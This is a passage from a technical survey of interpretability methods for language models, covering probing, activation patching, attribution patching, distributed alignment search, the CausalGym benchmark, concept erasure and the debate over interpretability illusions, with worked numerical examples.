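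Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing fails to predict grammatical performance and that behavioural tests remain the gold standard. The first conclusion is well supported for these probes and this benchmark, although a sample of 32 models leaves considerable uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship is still possible. Li and Kim would dispute that behavioural tests are the gold standard. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its content is, so BLiMP accuracy is an imperfect measure of grammatical knowledge too. Chen and Chin interpret the missing correlation as a sign that probes and behavioural tests measure different aspects of that knowledge.

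The result is much weaker evidence about whether any one model uses the structure. All 32 models could rely on their encoded trees and still show no correlation if they differed mainly in how well they handled rare words or competing nouns. A strong correlation could also appear without any model using the trees, if bigger models had both clearer trees and better grammar for unrelated reasons. The researchers say that without a correlation there was nothing to investigate further for causation, but that seems premature, because intervening on a single model could reveal an effect that a comparison across models hides.

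### What follows from success and from failure

When a linear probe succeeds on new words and beats a suitable control, a weighted sum of the activations at that layer and position is enough to extract the property. In a decoder model, this result can also help locate the mechanism. If a probe can read the subject's number at the distractor "senators" after layer 9, in sentences where the distractor itself gives no clue to that number, some attention head in the first nine layers must have moved the information there. The probe doesn't identify the head or show whether the model uses the information to choose the verb.

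We can conclude much less when a probe fails. The training set may be too small, or the subject's number may still be at "author" because the head that moves it is in a later layer. The number may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose the subject is plural when two coordinates have the same sign and singular when they have opposite signs. If we plot the coordinates, the plural cases occupy two opposite corners of a square and the singular cases occupy the other two. No straight line separates them, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right. The neurons in the next MLP layer could separate them easily.

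Information can also be spread over several positions. This may be why the probes in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* missed the object count in the middle layers of the image models. Those probes read one patch of the image at a time, and a patch that shows one object can contribute to the total without containing it.

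## Activation patching: replacing activations to test their effect

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information that a probe can decode from its activations. A researcher copies an activation from a run on one sentence into a run on another, then checks whether the output changes. Some papers call this causal tracing or interchange intervention.

### One patch, step by step

1. Choose a clean input that shows the behaviour, "The authors near the senators", and a corrupted input that changes the answer, "The author near the senators". Both need the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
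2. Run the model on the clean input and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one activation, such as the residual stream at "senators" after layer 12, with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers carry on from the altered vector.
6. Compare the three outputs on one metric, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
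7. Repeat for other activations and other pairs of sentences.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs, where LD is the logit difference:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 after patching:

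recovery = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

The patch closed 60 percent of the gap, a recovery of 0.6, which was enough to switch the verb from "is" to "are". A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Recovery is negative when a patch pushes the output further from the clean answer. The recoveries for different layers needn't add up to 1, because each layer passes on much of what it receives.

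The same normalisation works with other metrics. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models assemble a word from several tokens, measures how close a patch brings a late activation to the model's usual vector for that word.

In a decoder model, some patching results are known in advance. The first "The" comes before the word that changed, so its activations are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. Patching the embedding of "authors" fully restores the prediction, because the two inputs differ nowhere else. Patching the last position after the last layer does too, because the prediction depends only on that vector. Patches between these extremes are more informative. If recovery falls at "authors" and rises at "senators" between layers 10 and 13, attention moved the relevant information in those layers. Researchers therefore sweep over layers, positions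 and prompt pairs instead of reporting a single patch, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

### Causal mediation analysis

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) explains it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. The drug affects patients' health directly, but also indirectly, because some patients take aspirin for the headache and the aspirin affects their health too. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

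Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In one example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 percent of the time and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to its value from the "man" sentence. To measure its direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. In a related test on pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

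*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied activation patching to facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored one clean activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

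### Choices that change the answer

The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two can find different components. Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, and consider patching A alone:

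| Patch applied to A | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising (clean into corrupted) | no effect, because B is still corrupted | restores the behaviour |
| Noising (corrupted into clean) | breaks the behaviour | no effect, because B still works |

Denoising therefore tests something close to sufficiency, and noising tests something close to necessity. The results of both tests depend on the chosen pair of inputs, because patching doesn't change what the inputs have in common. The table also shows that an unchanged output is not a reliable sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* describes it as one. When C needs both signals, denoising A has no effect even though A supplies one of them.

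Denoising may identify only the last step of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects both words. Noising also identifies the head and the two embeddings.

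The effect of a patch also depends on how much it replaces. Patching the residual stream transfers everything earlier layers have written at that position, while patching one head's output transfers only that head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large patches, then moving to smaller ones, and finally patching the connections between components. Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did with MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of patching such a window was typically at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. A high peak may therefore reflect interactions between layers, so it doesn't show that the layer at its centre is important on its own.

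Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the input by repeating the factual experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They either added noise to the subject or replaced it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and it barely stood out with replacement. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

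They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The model's "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to into the prediction. On clean sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The researchers then restored the earlier heads that normally direct the name movers. Recovery was 1.04 when they corrupted the sentence by replacing the name, but only 0.49 when they used noise.

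Patching can also reveal different heads depending on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, but when they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three.

The choice of metric matters most for components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In the corrupted run, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than the cut-off for counting a head as important. The probability metric missed one of the two heads. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected both.

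Based on denoising experiments with decoder models of up to 6 billion parameters, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words rather than adding noise, and measuring effects with logit difference rather than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour logit difference, but they warn that a patch can improve it just by lowering the wrong answer's logit. In the earlier example, a patch that removed the model's preference between the two answers would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.4, without restoring any information about the correct answer. Checking each word's logit separately would help reveal this.

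### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Every patch requires another run, so the cost grows with the number of components times the number of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from DeepMind. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* introduced a cheaper approximation:

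estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation in the run to be patched, a′ is its replacement, and the gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the metric m changes with each coordinate of a. The model runs once on each input, and one backward pass then computes the gradient for every component.

The formula assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from a to a′. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and a patch changes the first token's score relative to the second from +6 to −6. The head's attention weight on the first token is σ(6) = 0.998 before the patch and σ(−6) = 0.002 after it, a fall of almost 1. But σ is nearly flat at +6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the formula gives a fall of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

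Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest of the network. They also found that when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. To correct for that, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real patches.

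The accuracy of attribution patching varies widely between settings. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large. The method also fails for any metric whose gradient is zero in the starting run, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean output, which is at its minimum there. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.006 between estimates and real patches. Replacing the gradients with coefficients from another attribution method raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes.

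Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that mattered, so correcting for it made the estimates worse. They add the second-order term for the whole network:

corrected estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

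H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. If the added term is large compared with the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

Another approach uses a few real patches to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for neurons they hadn't patched. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

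### What patching adds to a probe

In the two-coordinate model from the section on probing, a probe could perfectly read whether the subject is singular or plural from either coordinate. But copying h₁ from the plural run into the singular run gives a recovery of 1, while copying h₂ gives 0. The main difference between the methods is that patching gives evidence of an effect on the output, which probe accuracy can't provide.

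Activation patching also identifies the layers and tokens at which an activation affects the output. A probe can often read a property from the residual stream long after the model has finished using it, because information stays there until something overwrites it. A patch at that point would no longer change the verb the model predicts.

Activation patching doesn't require labels for the activations. The researcher supplies pairs of inputs and an output metric, but doesn't have to guess in advance which property a given head encodes. Patching also doesn't use a classifier, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the task by itself.

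However, an effect does not show which information in the patched vector caused it. Copying both coordinates of the toy model gives a recovery of 1 but does not show that only h₁ mattered. A real activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and patching it transfers every difference between its values in the two runs. At "senators", these differences might encode the subject's number, traces of the word "authors", and a verb choice the model has already computed.

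A careful choice of inputs narrows the possibilities, because whatever the runs have in common can't explain the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in":

- Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where the model handles the landmark.
- Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" help locate where it represents the language.
- To find where the model selects which fact to recall, they suggest patching between two longer versions of the prompt, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of".

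*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds two controls. One takes activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any effect can't depend on the particular tokens. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. For subject-verb agreement, the first control could use "The chefs near the senators". If patching in its activations also produces "are", the word "authors" wasn't essential. But the control can't distinguish the subject's number from a verb choice already made, because the two always change together in these sentences. Researchers can narrow the patch further by replacing the vector's value along a single direction.

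### Backup components

Ablation removes an activation instead of replacing it with one from a matched input. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation takes its value from another input. Noising is resample ablation with a carefully chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations, because ablation disrupts everything the component does, including functions unrelated to the behaviour under study.

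Ablation and noising can both underestimate a component's importance if other components compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution with the damage from removing it. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3.

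A ranking by ablation effect would therefore place this head too low. Compensation is usually incomplete, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a typical figure of 70 percent, so ablating an important head often still has a noticeable effect. Measuring direct contributions too helps to find heads that the ranking understates. Denoising can also help, because restoring one of several interchangeable components may be enough to bring the behaviour back. Researchers who suspect a backup can ablate it together with the main component.

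### Activations the model never normally produces

Copying only one coordinate in the toy model creates a vector such as (+1, −1), which no ordinary sentence would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the set of natural activations can take, exhaustively swapping coordinates will create such vectors. We know how the toy model responds to them because it is so simple, but in a real model, later layers might react in ways they never would in ordinary use.

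Matched inputs make unusual activations less likely but don't rule them out, because even a whole vector from a real sentence is inserted into a run on a different sentence. Researchers can also check how unusual the resulting activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared activations in Gemma 3 before and after each intervention. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.99 and their lengths changed by no more than 10 percent, roughly as much as activations differ between ordinary inputs. More persuasively, interventions at several positions caused similar shifts in activations, but only one position had the effect on confidence, which general disruption would explain poorly.

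*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes other remedies, such as choosing ablation values that cause the least distortion, or using a second trained model to move altered activations back towards the natural range. An unusual activation isn't always harmful, so the study also tests ways of detecting the harmful ones. It adds artificial pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, and because the researchers know where they are, they can tell which interventions work through them.

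### Results from a single prompt template

If every test sentence has the form "The authors near the senators", the subject is always the first noun, so a patching experiment may find a head that supplies the first noun's number whether or not that noun is the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested, and advise using several sets of corrupted inputs. A result is more convincing when it holds in a wider test, such as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's transfer of an intervention from English to Spanish.

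Activation patching can transfer poorly between templates. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. The study patched the residual stream between runs that used vectors from matching and mismatched templates. Average recovery was only 0.10 to 0.30. That average includes layers where patching should have little effect, so the differences between tasks are more informative. Patching worked well at particular layers for easy tasks but at no layer for hard ones.

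### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues then edited facts by changing the weights of the MLP layers that their tracing had identified. Their method, ROME, could make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there.

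At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. Across all layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

Edits scored an average of 99 percent at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, so scores varied little within a layer. This limits what the correlation can show, but Hase and colleagues report similar results with other models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success. They also designed an editing task that was closer to tracing, in which the edited model had to produce the correct fact from a noisy subject. Tracing results were related to editing success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

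The two results are compatible because patching and editing test different things. Patching shows which activations affect the answer in the unedited model, and *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that information may take effect in a different place from the parameters responsible for it. An edit only has to introduce a signal strong enough to change the answer, which may be possible at many layers. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how models recall facts, but comparing the success of edits directly is a better way to choose which layer to edit.

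## Intervening along a probe's direction

Patching a whole activation transfers every difference between two runs, but a researcher can use a probe to narrow the patch. The probe's weights define one direction in activation space, and the researcher can swap only the activation's value along that direction. If the verb then changes as predicted, that is evidence that the direction causally affects the model's output.

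### Swapping a single component

Let f(b) be the activation in the base run, such as the one on "The author near the senators", and f(s) the activation at the same place in the source run, on "The authors near the senators". Let **a** be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The patched activation is

f* = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

The formula replaces the base activation's value along **a** with the source activation's value, the dot product f(s)·a. Arora and colleagues call this a one-dimensional distributed interchange intervention. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to study syntax across languages.

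In the two-coordinate model from the section on probing, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 3h₁, and the output ignores h₂. A probe trained on both coordinates weights them equally, so a = (1/√2, 1/√2). Patching from the plural activation (+1, +1) into the singular one (−1, −1) gives

f(s)·a − f(b)·a = √2 − (−√2) = 2√2

f* = (−1, −1) + 2√2 · (1/√2, 1/√2) = (+1, +1)

The logit difference goes from −3 to +3 and the verb switches to "are", even though half of the direction's weight is on a coordinate that the output ignores. A successful intervention therefore shows that the direction overlaps with something the output depends on, but not that every part of the direction matters.

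### Other ways to choose the direction

The formula works with any direction, so researchers can use it to compare probes with other methods:

| Method | Direction | What it is fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | the classifier's weights | activations and labels |
| Difference-in-means | μ₁ − μ₂ | activations and labels |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) | activations and labels |
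| Principal component analysis | the direction of greatest variance | activations |
| k-means | the line between the centres of two clusters | activations |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | the direction whose swap best changes the output | the model's output |

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two classes, such as singular and plural, and Σ is the covariance matrix that the classes share. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations of the same class vary little.

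DAS starts from a random direction, carries out the swap on training pairs, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make the source sentence's answer more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. DAS can also learn several directions at once. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates. Researchers often score it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that work of this kind assumes a mapping with a low training loss is sufficient evidence for the hypothesis.

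### The CausalGym comparison

Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to compare these methods on the same tasks. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from an earlier set of grammar tests called SyntaxGym. They cover agreement, words that need a particular context (such as "any" and "himself"), sentences that are easy to misread, subordinate clauses, and links between distant words. The researchers tested the methods on nine Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, they generated 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs from templates, then used each pair in both directions, giving 400 training examples and 100 test examples.

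They score a swap by its log odds-ratio:

score = ln [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) · p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ]

Here y_b is the correct next word for the base sentence, y_s is the correct next word for the source sentence, p is the probability in the ordinary base run, and p* is the probability after the swap. Suppose "is" is 8 times as probable as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 3 times as probable as "is" after it. The score is ln(8 × 3) = ln 24 = 3.18, which equals the change in the logit difference, from −2.08 to +1.10. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect.

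The researchers learned a separate direction for every layer and every region of the sentence. They took the best region in each layer and averaged over layers, then over tasks. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, with the effect of replacing the whole activation for comparison:

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
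| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole activation | 4.20 | 4.36 |

The scores are logarithms, so a score of 9.95 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 21,000, and a score of 3.42 to multiplying them by about 31. The methods are much closer on the task with sentences like "The author near the senators", where DAS scores 4.93, the probe 4.16 and the whole activation 4.56.

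CausalGym's published scores for probes are probably too low. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that its released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affects the results on 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected the error and reran those tasks on models of five sizes. The effects of probes and difference-in-means rose nearly to that of replacing the whole activation, but DAS still scored highest on all 19 tasks at every size.

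The selectivity column gives each method's score minus its score on a control task, an idea borrowed from probing. Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct answers with arbitrary words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give", and kept the sentences in the same two classes. Renaming the answers doesn't change the activations or the classes, so a probe finds the same direction, and there is no reason to expect a swap along it to make "dog" more likely than "give". DAS trains again on the new answers, so it can search for a direction that produces them.

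DAS often finds such a direction. In one task, "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" should continue with "ever", and the same sentence starting with "The" should continue with "never". DAS scores 14.01 on this task in Pythia-6.9B, but its selectivity is only 0.73, so it can force the arbitrary words almost as strongly as the real ones. The probe scores about 6.1 with a selectivity of about 6.4. DAS is the most selective method in the three smallest models, but the probe is more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more.

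Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training. That seems right, but the control task is an easy test for a probe, which never trains on the output. A poor selectivity score does not prove that DAS found the wrong direction on the real task, but it does mean that a large effect is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. For example, on one of the hardest tasks, DAS scores 4.44, although replacing the whole activation scores only 0.32 and Pythia-6.9B chooses the right word only 52 percent of the time.

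### Directions that separate classes but don't change the output

Discriminant analysis uses the same labels as the probe, yet its directions barely outperform random ones. Arora and colleagues don't explain this, but its formula may be the reason. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 on one coordinate, where the standard deviation within each class is 1, and by 0.02 on another, where it is 0.001. The second coordinate separates the classes more cleanly. Discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 2/1 = 2 and 0.02/0.001² = 20,000. The direction therefore lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, so a swap moves the activation by about 0.02 and leaves the large difference in place. Performance varies by task, however. In Pythia-6.9B, discriminant analysis scores 0.04 on agreement across a prepositional phrase but 2.22 on agreement across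 one type of relative clause.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe the same problem in probes that predict a number instead of a class. If the coordinates are the principal components of the activations, the probe's weight on each one is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that coordinate and the target, σ² is the coordinate's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a coordinate that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. With two classes, unpenalised regression on the labels gives the same direction as discriminant analysis, so this explanation probably applies to CausalGym's result too.

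Emneby and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They trained probes to predict the person's birth year, swapped activations between people along each probe's direction, and compared the decade the model then predicted with the source person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as without a swap. The best penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for DAS. Its direction was 26 degrees from the DAS direction, compared with 85 degrees for the unpenalised probe.

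Testing on new names would have exposed the bad probe, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the unpenalised probe predicted better even on held-out data, and intervening along its direction still had almost no effect on the output. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention, since too large a penalty also does harm. Their evidence covers only one large model and no classifier probes, but CausalGym reports a similar pattern for classifier probes in Pythia-70M, where a suitable penalty raised their effect from 1.72 to 2.70.

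A failed swap may mean that the model doesn't use the property, or that the probe found a direction that predicts the property well but hardly affects the network. A researcher should try at least a penalised probe and difference-in-means before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

### Removing a property

A researcher can also erase a property, instead of swapping its value, and see whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed the activation's component along the classifier's direction, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier could recover the property, then measured how much BERT's word predictions deteriorated. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.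 A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance.

The repetition is necessary because a property can be present more than once. If the first classifier in the two-coordinate model used h₂, removing h₂ would leave h₁ intact, and a second classifier would still be right every time. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a single formula. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if all classes have the same average activation, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, this requires a change along only one direction.

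Both methods target linear classifiers, but the rest of the network isn't linear. In the earlier example, the subject is plural when two coordinates have the same sign and singular when they have opposite signs. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and the next MLP layer could still read the subject's number. If erasing a property has no effect on the output, the model may still be using a nonlinear encoding of it.

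A change in the model's output after erasure can also mislead, because the erased directions may contain other information. Removing random directions as a control helps only partly, since they probably contain less of any information the model needs. Erasure also doesn't tell us which answer to expect instead, whereas swapping singular for plural should make the model produce "are".

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two measurements for these problems. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention transforms the target property, and selectivity (in a different sense from CausalGym's) is how well it spares other properties. Because nobody can directly inspect what a model encodes, the study measures both with separate validation probes. After a complete removal, a validation probe should give every value of the property the same probability. This is a useful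 check on an erasure, but it has the limits of probing, including the risk that the validation probe misses an encoding the model can use.

### How one direction can do more than the whole activation

In CausalGym, swapping one direction found by DAS had more than twice the effect of replacing the entire activation. This is surprising because the entire activation includes that direction.

The two-coordinate model shows how this can happen. Swapping along a = (0.92, 0.38), a direction halfway between h₁ and the probe's diagonal, turns (−1, −1) into (1.41, 0) and raises the logit difference from −3 to 4.24. Replacing the whole activation raises it only to 3. The swap uses the change in h₂, which doesn't affect the output, to push h₁ beyond its value for any real sentence. Swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers the logit difference by 1.24. The two effects, 7.24 and −1.24, add up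 to 6, the effect of the full replacement.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds approximately in any model whose output changes smoothly. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. When all the input pairs depend on the same output direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole activation, is

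½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and the ratio is 1.21. At the final activation of real models, on tasks with two fixed answers, they found a median angle of 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

They then trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the final activation before the output, replacing the whole vector reproduces the source run's prediction exactly, so any larger effect must come from DAS. With its usual training objective, DAS exceeded the effect of full replacement in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. That objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source answer, even beyond what the model would ever produce on its own. When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the effect of full replacement, it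 typically came within about 3 percent of that effect.

In the six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Much of the extra effect disappeared when the researchers held the later layers' attention weights fixed, so the learned direction was partly changing where the model attended. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, but they are a reason to report the whole-activation result alongside that of any learned direction.

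### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful swap can create a signal that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first value has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third normally carries the input to the output.

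We can also swap along a = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which ignores h₃, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has used the difference in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on two-name sentences like those in the section on activation patching, which should end with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier work had found that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP layer after them contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction for name position in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100 percent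 means that it preferred the wrong name on average:

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect on anything later. Removing the component of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is genuine. They expect similar illusions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. Such illusions could also explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers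 where causal tracing doesn't locate it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and consider such effects to be facts about how networks distribute information. Their main technical objection is that the test would also reject h₃, the one direction everybody accepts in the three-value network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

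That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the subspace spanned by the remaining vector, which means scaling that vector back to length 1. The swap then changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so h₃ passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line as what remains of h₃. The small network illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to check whether the test detects it. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's division into disconnected, dormant and genuine directions is artificial, since rotating the coordinates can exchange their roles.

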